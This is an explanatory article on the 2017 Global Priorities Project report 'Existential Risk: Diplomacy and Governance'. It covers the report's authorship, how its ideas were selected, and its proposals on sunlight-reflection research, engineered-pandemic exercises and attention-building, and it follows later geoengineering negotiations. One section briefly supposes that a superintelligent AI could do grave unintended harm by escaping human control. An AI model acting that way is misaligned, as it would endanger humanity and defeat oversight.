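# The Global Priorities Project's report "Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance" (2017)

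## Why the report was written and how its proposals were chosen, 2014–2016

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017) is a report for diplomats on how countries can work together to make human extinction and comparably serious disasters less likely. Its authors are Sebastian Farquhar, John Halstead, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Stefan Schubert, Haydn Belfield and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs paid for the work, and the authors launched it at the Finnish Embassy in London on 3 February 2017. The report recommends governing research on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, planning internationally for engineered pandemics, and building attention to existential risk in general. It also describes the dangers of artificial intelligence but makes no proposals specific to them. Halstead told the student newspaper Cherwell that the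 aim was to suggest things diplomats could do (*World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report*, 2017).

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), both in Oxford, set up the Global Priorities Project (GPP) in 2014 as a joint policy project. CEA was a charity that promoted using evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. FHI, which has since closed, was a university research institute on existential risk. The project had around one and a half full-time staff, according to Grace (2014), *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*. It worked on prioritisation, meaning which problems deserve money and attention first. Cotton-Barratt liked putting numbers on such comparisons, but warned that for long-run effects the best quantified models might still be worse than qualitative arguments.

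Five of the six authors had already surveyed the dangers in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, written for the Global Challenges Foundation (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016). The Finnish commission was for something narrower, a set of policy priorities for the international community.

In July 2016, while the report was still in progress, CEA's trustees decided to merge the GPP and three other teams under a single management. MacAskill, the new chief executive, wrote in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (2016) that CEA was reasonably likely to play down or drop the GPP name. By December, CEA's *Fundraising for 2017* (2016) had listed the still unpublished report among the year's accomplishments. It also called the GPP "insufficiently focused" and put the chance of expanding CEA's policy work in the coming year at 40%. The report therefore came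 out under the name of a project that had stopped being a separate team about half a year earlier. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017), credited the work to FHI and left out the GPP.

### What makes a risk existential

"Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance" assesses how serious a risk is by its scope (how many people it would affect), its severity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability. Only scope and severity determine whether a risk is existential. A broken arm is personal and damaging, a severe regional epidemic is local and catastrophic, and global warming of 6°C is global and catastrophic. An asteroid that ends the species is global and fatal, and the report is about risks in this last category. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's premature extinction, or the permanent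 and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. This definition also includes a disaster that leaves survivors who can never rebuild society.

Probability comes in afterwards, when someone has to decide which of these risks to work on. The authors thought natural events very unlikely to extinguish humanity in the next hundred years and suspected that the greater threat comes from human activity. They also remark that small yearly probabilities accumulate. As an illustration, suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, the same every year and independent of the years before. The chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, about 90.5%, which leaves a chance of about 9.5% that it happens at least once. (The 0.1% is invented for the example; it is nobody's estimate.)

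### Why countries do too little

Reducing existential risk is a global public good. It benefits all countries whether or not they paid for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. If a country with 1% of the world's people pays for a protective action alone, it bears the full cost, but its citizens receive only about 1% of the benefit if that benefit is spread evenly across everyone alive. On self-interest alone, the country will act only when the benefit to the world is more than a hundred times the cost, so it will pass up an action worth fifty times its cost.

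*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* describes the same free riding between generations. Most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival are not yet born and have no say in politics, while those who would have to pay for it are today's voters. If nine-tenths of the benefit in the example went to future people, the country's present citizens would receive only 0.1% of the total, so the total benefit would have to be at least a thousand times the country's cost for them to break even.

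Two further obstacles have less to do with incentives. First, engineered pathogens or sunlight reflection would pose unprecedented dangers, so governments have few existing treaties or institutions to adapt. The report compares this position to the arrival of nuclear weapons. Second, people judge such risks badly. They tend to treat what they can easily recall as important, and nobody can recall a human extinction. They also respond poorly to the size of a problem. The report cites a 1992 experiment in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups offered $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

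The report's psychological claim, that biases lead people to underestimate existential risks, needs some correction in light of later work. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people for the chance of human extinction this century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. In a separate survey of 80 specialists, the median had been 6%. Such answers depend a lot on wording, and in an earlier study only 3.1% of participants thought humanity would last a hundred years or less. Still, the public does not seem to think extinction too unlikely to bother with.

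Americans in the same research ranked extinction sixth of eight public issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. When asked about extinction by itself, 63% of another American sample had agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Coleman and colleagues also tried to help some participants grasp the scale of extinction by first asking them about a threat to a city of one million. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which people said preventing it should come first from 20% to 9.5%, but did not detectably change how they traded extinction off against the other issues. Scope neglect therefore exists, but correcting it may not change people's priorities much.

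Free riding is hardest to overcome at the global level, because no world government exists to collect taxes and provide public goods, and states join treaties only if they consent. "Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance" cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting substances, as evidence that states can cooperate anyway. The treaty came into force in 1989, only a few years after scientists discovered significant human damage to the ozone layer. Although it has no central enforcement body and the generation that signed it bore the costs, nearly all states have ratified it, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by the middle of the century.

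The Montreal Protocol is a good counterexample to the claim that free riding always prevents cooperation. It is weaker evidence about existential risk, because negotiators in the 1980s were responding to damage that scientists had already found, while most of the dangers in the report have not yet produced anything to measure. The report acknowledges that many existential risks may be much harder to resolve.

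### Parfit's comparison

*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* uses an argument from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why extinction deserves special treatment among disasters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1% would prevent nearly all of human history from happening. If that is right, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction has an enormous expected value, which is the probability of success multiplied by the value of success.

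Parfit seems to assume that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would eventually recover, and the report notes that this may not be a safe assumption. It adds that reasonable people disagree about the ethics and that overconfidence in the conclusion would be unjustified. It also gives a second argument that does not depend on Parfit's. Governments already accept duties to later generations. They plan nuclear waste storage over timescales of up to a million years, and the usual definition of sustainable development protects the ability of future people to meet their needs. A catastrophe that left future generations nothing would clearly breach such a duty. This argument is probably more useful to a foreign ministry because it rests on principles that states have already endorsed.

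Schubert, who co-wrote the 2017 report, later helped test Parfit's claim that most people see a greater difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave participants three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% rather than Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible, which addressed the weakness the report had pointed out. Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans said the greater difference was between the second and third.

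After a short reminder to consider the long-term consequences, the share who agreed with Parfit rose to 50% among the British and 39% among the Americans. When participants were told that survivors would have a long future better than today in every way, the shares rose to 77% and 67%. The researchers think people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future. That seems partly right, but inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because half of the British and most of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder.

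### From 107 ideas to three

On 8 and 9 February 2016 the GPP brought twenty academics and policy-makers from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden to Oxford. Their task, as the Future of Humanity Institute described it, was to find concrete objectives for the next five to ten years. Researchers from the two Oxford organisations had, in the main, fixed the broader strategic goals beforehand. The participants produced more than 140 ideas, then ranked them in one session on impact and one on tractability, meaning how easy it would be to make progress. Three came out on top:

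- side-events on existential risk at major conferences such as Davos or the Munich Security Conference
- a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies
- international scenario planning for engineered pandemics

More ideas came from the authors' brainstorming and from a joint working session in June 2016 between the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Researchers also travelled to Helsinki, where, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, they discussed policy with several Finnish government agencies and attended meetings at the Office of the President. The authors say they held workshops in several places, including the foreign ministry in Helsinki, which funded the report.

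The report's appendix puts the total number of ideas generated at 107, fewer than FHI had counted from the February workshop alone. The report does not explain the difference, but similar suggestions may have been merged before the count.

To check for gaps, the team sorted ideas in several ways. One was by stage of a disaster. Prevention makes the event less likely or stops it becoming existential, response deals with its immediate impact, endurance keeps people alive through the aftermath, and recovery helps survivors rebuild. Another separated measures against a single risk from those that help with many. A third ran from direct work, such as dismantling nuclear weapons, to capacity-building through research, training or new institutions, which only makes later risk reduction easier.

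The team then removed duplicates and ideas that were too general to imply any action, could be pursued by only one particular actor, or were irrelevant to the international community. Each member independently scored the remaining ideas, in random order, on how hard they would be to implement, how much value they would create and how many resources already went towards them. The team kept the fifteen ideas with the highest total scores and added two that had just missed the cut, because their categories would otherwise have had no ideas left.

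That should make seventeen, but the appendix table of initial ideas has sixteen entries. The seventeenth is presumably a World Bank fund for pandemic emergencies, which is among the six ideas of the next round but had not appeared before. Four of the sixteen went forward, two of them in altered form. The team combined another four, including a training course for diplomats and a UN centre on existential risk, into one new proposal to build international attention. It dropped the remaining eight, though it kept one of them, a study of how technology will change diplomacy, as part of the research-funding idea.

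The reasons for dropping ideas are brief, and most of them are practical:

- **Stockpiling agreements.** Countries would struggle to share stocks of essentials fairly in a global catastrophe, and the authors were unsure that large stockpiles are worth their cost.
- **Support for whistleblowers.** The team found it difficult to do responsibly in a way that built on the existing system.
- **Liability insurance for risky pathogen research.** Laboratories would have had to cover the expected cost to society of a possible accident. The authors called this plausible, but a matter for synthetic biologists, and a recent American advisory process on such research had closed.
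- **Research funding.** A dramatic increase in money for existential risk research reached the last six and fell after workshop feedback, which the authors do not describe.

Whatever other faults the selection process had, the team did not simply protect its favourite proposals. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, who made up half the team, had published a working paper in favour of the insurance idea in March 2016, yet the team dropped it. The team also dropped the proposal for more research funding, which would have suited institutes like their own.

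Of February's top three, only pandemic planning became a separate recommendation in the final report. The idea behind the conference side-events carried over into the proposal to build attention, but the food prize does not appear even in the table of sixteen. FHI had praised the side-events and the prize because a single well-resourced group could deliver them, which was plausibly a drawback in a report for governments. The third final recommendation, on sunlight reflection, entered the table as a treaty for decisive action in the event of extreme climate change, and the team redirected it towards geoengineering.

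### How far to trust the selection

Independent scoring in random order is a sensible precaution because it stops one forceful colleague from swaying the rest and keeps the order of the list from favouring particular ideas. It cannot correct an assumption that all the scorers share. The appendix also prints verdicts without scores, so a reader cannot tell how far apart the fifteenth and sixteenth ideas were. The team reshaped several ideas after scoring them, so the totals are little guide to how geoengineering governance or attention-building would have scored in their final form.

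The authors admit much of this. They wrote that they had not been comprehensive, and that a group with another perspective would very likely have produced different ideas. They also worried that a proper assessment might need a single person expert in both existential risk and the relevant field. The February workshop supports the first admission, since FHI reported so little overlap between different groups' lists that even 140 ideas probably did not exhaust the possibilities.

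The results also show a more specific bias towards capacity-building. Workshop participants tended to rank it above direct measures such as larger national reserves of food and fertiliser, and FHI allowed that this might reflect the participants' expertise. All three final recommendations also favour capacity-building, and none is mainly about enduring or recovering from a catastrophe. *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* gives a reasonable defence of this preference. It argues that when nobody yet knows what specific steps a new risk requires, building knowledge and institutions comes first. It adds that capacity-building is valuable only because it makes later direct work possible.

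In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the whole field of existential risk. They argued that its dominant approach rests on contestable moral views held by an unrepresentative few, and that the field should diversify and make its policy recommendations more democratic. The safeguards used in 2016 only partly address this criticism. The authors consulted more than fifty researchers and policy-makers, included diplomats in the discussions and took specialist advice on each surviving proposal. These steps help to catch errors but do little to widen the range of people who decide what counts as a priority, and the February participants came from five rich Western countries.

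Schubert and colleagues found some support for Cremer and Kemp's criticism. They put the extinction question to people who had named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 sided with Parfit, compared with fewer than one in four of the general public. The sample is tiny and came through effective altruist channels, but the gap is very large. In the report's favour, its case to governments also rests on free riding and duties to future generations, which a reader can accept while rejecting Parfit's view, and any foreign ministry could decline its three recommendations. The criticism applies more strongly to the choice of agenda, because ministries had no way to weigh the proposals that a broader group might have made.

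## What the report recommended in February 2017, and what it said about AI

For each of its three recommendations, the report describes what was already happening, the proposal, its possible benefits and how hard it would be to carry out. All three are modest, and none involves states negotiating a new treaty straight away.

### Governing research on reflecting sunlight

Solar radiation management (SRM) means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, and the leading method would put sulphate particles in the stratosphere. The Global Priorities Project expected governments to come under strong pressure to use SRM one day, because the climate responds so slowly. Warming lags carbon dioxide emissions by 25 to 50 years, and about 40% of the peak concentration should still be in the air a thousand years later. A government that waits until warming becomes painful therefore can't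 reverse it quickly by cutting emissions. SRM was the only method the authors knew of that could lower temperatures both quickly and cheaply. They also cited the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who estimated that if emissions stay medium-high, there is about a 10% chance of 6°C of eventual warming and about a 3% chance of 10°C. The authors called these estimates highly uncertain.

According to the report, termination shock is the only known direct effect of SRM that could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe. If countries maintained a very thick veil of particles, then stopped suddenly and did not resume within a few months, the warming the veil had held back would arrive very fast. A world war or terrible pandemic might make them stop, and the rapid warming could then add a second disaster.

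Moral hazard would make this worse. If the prospect of a cheap fix weakens efforts to cut emissions, the veil has to get thicker over time, and losing it would cause a bigger shock. SRM could also cause political conflict. One country could deploy it alone, another could try to counteract it, and people might blame it for ordinary bad weather.

The Global Priorities Project wanted more research on solar radiation management (SRM). It argued that rejecting the technology too early could be as risky as using it too early, since pressure to use it may come whether or not anyone has studied it properly. In 2017 most of the research was computer modelling, but some scientists wanted outdoor tests. Large tests could harm neighbouring countries, and no treaty dealt specifically with SRM.

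Some campaign groups wanted the Convention on Biological Diversity to take the lead on governing deployment. The authors doubted that this would work, partly because the convention covers only threats to biodiversity and partly because, they wrote, the United States is "not a signatory". In fact, the United States signed the convention in 1993, but their point still holds because it has never ratified the convention and so is not a party to it.

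The proposal itself is that diplomats should raise awareness of SRM, with a view to eventually agreeing rules for research. The rules should fit the activity. A legal regime for computer modelling would be excessive, but a field test that might cause harm across a border could need international oversight. As a guide, the Global Priorities Project offered the Oxford Principles, which Steve Rayner and colleagues developed after the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on geoengineering:

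1. Regulate geoengineering as a public good.
2. Involve the public in decisions about it.
3. Disclose research and publish the results openly.
4. Assess the impacts independently.
5. Have governance in place before deployment.

The principles leave open whether states should impose such rules or scientists should adopt them voluntarily. The report also pointed to a more concrete draft code of conduct by Anna-Maria Hubert and David Reichwein. One article of the code recommends an international scheme to compensate people harmed by geoengineering, which the report suggested might particularly interest diplomats.

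"Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance" took no position on whether to start governing the deployment of solar radiation management (SRM) as well as research into it, because experts disagreed. Some thought it was too early, since nobody can know in advance what form the technology will take and early rules may not fit it. Negotiating those rules could also take many years and hold up useful research. Other experts thought large field tests should wait until at least some rules for deployment exist, since otherwise the technology might be ready before the rules are. The fifth Oxford Principle doesn't settle the disagreement, because it requires governance before deployment but doesn't specify how long before.

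Since outdoor research is unlikely to pose an existential risk, the expected benefits are indirect. Scientists would learn more about a technology that might one day be needed, and states would begin a process that could lead to proper control of its use. The Global Priorities Project accepted that even discussing research rules might create moral hazard, and suggested a public agreement that SRM does not excuse a failure to cut emissions. Rules might also stifle good research or fail to stop reckless projects. The Project thought that following the principles should avoid both problems. That seems too confident, since it also described the principles as high-level and open to interpretation.

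On ease of progress, the report cited an estimate by David Keith and Andy Parker that research on solar radiation management (SRM) received only around $11 million a year as of 2013. From this it concluded that the area was not overcrowded and that extra political work had a relatively high chance of making a difference. But low funding doesn't show that more work would succeed, and many of the scientists and environmental groups whose support the plan needs oppose SRM. They might welcome rules that restrain it, or refuse to discuss rules for fear of making it look acceptable.

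The report also overstated the legal gap at this point by saying that international law places no control on SRM. Earlier, it had said only that it was unclear how the law applied to SRM, and had noted that experts disagree.

### Planning for engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic starts with a pathogen deliberately altered to be more harmful, whether its release is intentional or accidental. The Global Priorities Project considered natural pandemics very unlikely to end humanity. Of 833 recorded plant and animal extinctions since 1500, researchers had attributed only 31 to infectious disease, and none of the mammals or amphibians on that list lived all over the world as humans do. The Project also did not think any existing biological weapon could cause extinction, but it worried about the coming decades, as biotechnology improves and expertise spreads.

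Several international bodies already had some responsibility for such an outbreak, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Organisation for Animal Health and Interpol. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, also obliges its members to help a country that an attack has endangered. But the Global Priorities Project found three gaps in the existing plans:

- Most were for natural outbreaks.
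- Plans for deliberate outbreaks tended to assume known diseases, such as plague or smallpox, rather than altered ones.
- Most were national or regional, although a few bioterrorism exercises had involved international actors.

"Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance" proposed international plans for very severe engineered pandemics, which health and security officials would test together. The three usual kinds of exercise are tabletop, functional and full-scale. In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through what they would do at each stage of an imagined crisis. In a functional exercise, they carry out some of those actions, usually to test coordination, without sending out staff and equipment. A full-scale exercise involves sending out both and includes every responder named in the plan. Programmes normally begin with tabletop exercises.

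Engineered outbreaks need different plans from natural ones. Investigators would have to find out whether the cause was an attack or a laboratory accident, since the right response depends on which it was. An attack might begin in several places at once, making it harder to contain within one region, and standard countermeasures might not work.

The Global Priorities Project expected the main benefit to be awareness of how well or badly prepared countries are. Its precedent was a smallpox exercise that exposed poor preparation in the United States. The report says this was partly why the American government bought enough vaccine for every citizen in 2002. The precedent is encouraging, but the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in autumn 2001 must also have had a lot to do with the purchase.

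The report presented an international tabletop exercise as achievable, but not reform of the WHO or the Biological Weapons Convention, at least not quickly, since revising a treaty usually takes years. It therefore suggested that a core group of states and interested bodies work on engineered pandemics alongside the formal institutions and report back to them. This is the most practical part of the recommendation because it needs neither a new mandate nor everyone's consent.

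Trust is the harder problem, because joint planning may require countries to reveal what their defences against biological threats can and can't do. The Global Priorities Project concluded that thorough planning may be possible only among close allies, and suggested starting with the European Union and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That undercuts its third complaint about existing plans, because exercises among allies would be wider than national ones but would still leave out the rival powers whose cooperation matters most when nobody yet knows who released a pathogen.

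The report also made a side recommendation to increase funding for the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. The bank had announced the facility in May 2016, after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa. Significant international funds had arrived there only in October 2014, when cases had already risen tenfold since July. The facility was to offer low-income countries up to $500 million in insurance, with donor countries paying the premiums, and a replenishable cash fund of $50–100 million for diseases that the insurance might not cover. Part of the insurance money would come from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

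The Global Priorities Project thought the facility could help in an engineered pandemic if the conditions for payment were broad enough, and might encourage countries to improve their health systems if doing so lowered their premiums. But even fully paid out, the facility would have covered less than 9% of the $7 billion that Ebola alone had cost in response and recovery. The project put the cost of adequate health systems in the countries concerned at about $3.4 billion a year, and said that helping poorer countries meet WHO standards was perhaps more important than emergency finance.

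### Building attention to existential risk

The third and broadest recommendation was to build attention to existential risk. The Global Priorities Project argued that this work has to start early because states act together only after an issue has had attention for a long time. Experts recognised climate change as a serious risk in the 1950s, but governments did not set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change until 1988. Even the narrow protocol against blinding laser weapons came into force twelve years after a state first raised the issue. The report suggested five ways to build attention and acknowledged a weakness in each.

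| Route | What it would involve | Admitted weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A resolution on human extinction, probably in the UN General Assembly | Most states would carry on as before |
| Reports | Studies by universities, governments or UN bodies | Too many reports lead to no action |
| Training courses | A day on existential risk within existing courses for officials | Slow to spread, and people may not change how they work |
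| Representatives for future generations | A UN high commissioner, or national ministers, commissioners or committees | Others can ignore a weak office, or leave all concern for the future to it |
| A UN office | A team within an existing UN body, which might later become independent | The same danger, plus disputes over jurisdiction and a need for steady funding |

A declaration would mostly be useful later, as a text for negotiators to cite, though drafting it would also teach some officials about existential risk. Training is the easiest option to try, and the authors had already taught a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Existing models for representing future generations included a ministerial post in Sweden, a parliamentary committee in Finland and a commissioner in Wales. There was little evidence on whether such offices work, and a commissioner might spend the time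 on pollution or cultural heritage rather than existential risk. The UN had considered a high commissioner for future generations in 2013, but the idea had stalled by the time of the report.

"Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance" did not rank the five routes, so a foreign ministry that accepted the whole argument would still have to decide what to do first. The routes also carry different dangers. A report that nobody reads wastes little more than the time spent writing it, whereas a powerless UN office could make matters worse, because other agencies might then ignore the problem.

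The Global Priorities Project also considered making it a crime against humanity to create a significant risk of human extinction recklessly and negligently, but decided against recommending it. It said prosecutors can act only on completed acts against an identifiable group, which would be too late if humanity were already extinct. Changing this would require amending the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. That would be difficult, and it might not change the behaviour of those taking the biggest risks, because key states have not ratified the statute. The Project wanted to win wider support among states before attempting anything so binding. Oxford's press release, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, was less cautious, and listed writing specific commitments into international law among the steps that would help.

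The report said that the effect of more attention is extremely difficult to model. All five routes could succeed and still lead to nothing, and risks might fall without any UN involvement. The hope was that attention would lend legitimacy to people already working on the problem, or persuade even one senior person to make it a mission. The report warned that publicity is hard to take back and that bad framing could alienate the researchers whose cooperation is essential. It also predicted that efforts would stall several times before succeeding, which makes it hard to tell a slow success from a failure. International action often follows a shared trauma, but with existential risk the trauma might come too late for action to help.

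### Artificial intelligence in the report

The report devotes four paragraphs to artificial intelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that can outperform humans at all relevant intelligence tasks, and cites a 2014 survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and a 75% chance of superintelligence within the following thirty years. Multiplying the two gives at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070, though survey medians can't strictly be combined this way. The Global Priorities Project warned that the sample was small, that the choice of experts may have biased it, and that subjective opinions are unreliable, but still thought the answers justified taking the possibility seriously.

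The report described two ways superintelligence could add to existential risk. Superintelligence could make other dangers worse by upsetting political balances or helping people create and use other dangerous technologies. It could also do grave harm unintentionally, because a system so powerful and opaque would be hard to keep working for human good. Researchers had only recently recognised some of the technical problems involved, and superintelligence could be an existential risk in itself if it came before they had solved them.

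The passage gives chess and searching data as examples of what AI could do better than people. As of December 2026, the strongest systems can solve famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The report sets no test for "human-level", so this does not settle whether the survey's forecast was right, but a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 now looks, if anything, cautious.

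The recommendations cover AI only through their general call for attention to existential risk, and the published shortlist contains no AI proposal. The Global Priorities Project's summary for busy readers names nuclear war and engineered pandemics but not AI, referring only to "emerging technologies". Oxford's press release does not mention AI.

### The same researchers' AI policy work in 2016

Despite the omission, at least one of the report's authors was interested in AI. On 24 May 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into robotics and AI. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records him saying that the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists,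 but thought they knew the technology better than outsiders.

He advised against trying to settle the long-term questions, because he thought it was too early to answer them definitively. Instead, he said, legislators should write near-term rules that would still make sense if AI became radically more capable, because early arrangements tend to last. He suggested that people should stay meaningfully involved in important decisions, and that it might be worth thinking hard before letting machines decide to kill. He also told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that too few people were studying how to make AI systems understandable. He said such work would be premature for most technologies, but the possible effects of AI were extreme enough to justify starting early.

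Others in the same circle were also working on AI policy. In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held a four-day workshop on policies for responsible AI development. That year, the Institute responded to a White House request for information on the future of AI. In December Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn released a working paper on what policy for machine superintelligence should aim for. Flynn is among the people thanked for comments in the diplomacy report.

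The report does not explain why it makes no AI proposal, so any explanation is inference. The Global Priorities Project may have thought it too early for one, as Cotton-Barratt's evidence might suggest. That can't be the whole explanation, because SRM posed the same difficulty and the report still recommended rules for research and more awareness among diplomats. It could have proposed something similar for AI. A more likely explanation is that the most useful steps in 2016 seemed to be for AI researchers rather than foreign ministries, and the selection process removed ideas that mattered mainly to one research community. FHI also had other outlets for its AI work, which would have made a place in this report less important.

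In written evidence to the British inquiry, the GPP, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and two other institutes suggested a commission on AI like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. In October 2016 the inquiry's MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to develop principles for AI and advise on regulation. The FHI noted that the MPs cited the GPP's submission in making this recommendation.

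It is less clear what the government did next. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote that the government had announced in January 2017 that it intended to create the commission. The UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page dates the government's response to 16 January. A day later, the Royal Society (2017) published a reaction that welcomed only a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise to set principles and regulation, which sounds much vaguer than a promise to create a commission.

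No standing commission of the kind the MPs described appears to have followed. According to WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, by mid-2018 ministers were giving AI work to an Office for Artificial Intelligence, a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and an AI Council. The council had produced a roadmap by the time of the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). These bodies' work partly overlapped with that of the proposed commission, but it is unclear whether ministers saw them as a substitute for it.

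The Warnock comparison has outlasted the proposal. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, a speaker again cited the IVF committee as a model, this time for superintelligence, and said it had set a global standard long before science made the practice possible (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But Warnock's committee began work in 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born, so it is a good precedent for governing a technology soon after it arrives, but not before it exists.

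## Geoengineering research and pandemic exercises since 2017

Since 2017, governments have not agreed on any international rules for research on solar radiation management (SRM), and each pandemic exercise has matched only part of what the report recommended. Even when a later event matches a recommendation, the report may not have caused it, because many of the people involved were already working on these problems and some had advised the authors. The report thanks David Keith, one of the scientists behind Harvard's planned SRM experiment, and Tom Inglesby, whose centre at Johns Hopkins University ran two of the exercises described below.

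### Halstead's 2018 article

John Halstead, one of the report's six authors, returned to SRM in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk* (*Futures*, 2018). He asked whether scientists should study the leading method, putting particles into the stratosphere. In his introduction to the article, *Climate change geoengineering and existential risk*, he explains that the article assumes reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important.

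On that assumption, Halstead thought the technology would eliminate the environmental existential risk from climate change, which he put between less than 1% and 3.5%. But it would also create serious security risks, since states could come into conflict over who controls the temperature. He found it extremely unclear whether SRM would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and wanted extensive work to prevent that. He concluded that it is uncertain whether research is justifiable at all, though there is a tentative case for research focused on security.

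The 2017 report treated more research as valuable so long as rules accompanied it, whereas Halstead was unsure about research in general. He also said that two of the dangers the report had stressed, termination shock and deployment by a single country, were overstated. The difference on termination shock is partly one of emphasis, because the report had already said that an SRM system might be made very resilient if many countries knew how to run it.

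Researchers disagree about termination shock. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, considered it the most worrying way in which SRM could contribute to a global catastrophe. The disagreement seems to be about how likely a disaster is to disable every country capable of resuming SRM and how heavily the world would be relying on SRM by then, neither of which experiments with particles can settle.

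Halstead's view of unilateral deployment has since gained some support. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a Harvard researcher's conclusion that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate. Powerful states could still compete over it. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly see geoengineering as a source of strategic advantage, while governance lags behind. If so, Halstead was right to put security first, and a code of conduct for scientists would do little about the largest danger.

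### Two failed resolutions

The Global Priorities Project had expected the UN Environment Programme to be responsible for governing geoengineering. Two attempts to start an international process did take place in the programme's governing body, the UN Environment Assembly, but both failed.

In March 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries asked for a report on geoengineering and ways to govern it. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Resolution on Geoengineering* (2019), they reduced the request to a compilation of existing research and UN resolutions, but the United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil still blocked it. American negotiators wanted to leave the subject to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which was due to cover it in its next assessment. A contributor to Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* thought the failure was a bad sign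 for any long-term oversight because the original draft was so modest.

Switzerland tried again in 2024, this time with Monaco. As Dawn reported, the first version would have created an expert group to examine the uses, risks and ethics of SRM. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, describe three camps:

- African countries wanted the resolution to mention their environment ministers' 2023 call for a global mechanism for "non-use" of SRM.
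- The United States, backed by Saudi Arabia, thought the resolution put policy ahead of science. It wanted any assessment to include possible benefits and preferred to rely on an existing scientific programme.
- The European Union wanted a broad assessment that referred explicitly to the precautionary principle.

Delegates could not agree even on the last compromise, which was to explore the need for a repository of information, and Switzerland withdrew the resolution on 29 February.

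Accounts differ on how far African opposition was to blame for the resolution's withdrawal. Biermann and Gupta, who favour non-use, emphasise that African governments stood firm. DSG, a group that works on the governance of solar geoengineering, says in *A Controversial SRM Resolution Was Withdrawn at UNEA-6* that the African countries strongly opposed SRM but did not oppose adopting the resolution. These accounts are compatible, since a government can reject a technology and still want a UN body to collect information about it.

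Positions also hardened between the two attempts. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Senegal and Mexico had backed the Swiss proposal in 2019. By 2024 the African countries were negotiating together for a reference to non-use, with Mexico's support. The report had called for more diplomatic awareness as a first step towards rules for research. The two negotiations did raise awareness in a sense, because they forced diplomats to take positions, but they led to an argument over whether the research should happen.

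### Experiments, companies and bans

The best-known test of the report's approach was SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment that would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon to study how the particles behave. Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019. The team planned a first flight over northern Sweden in June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the committee recommended waiting until the public had been consulted. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

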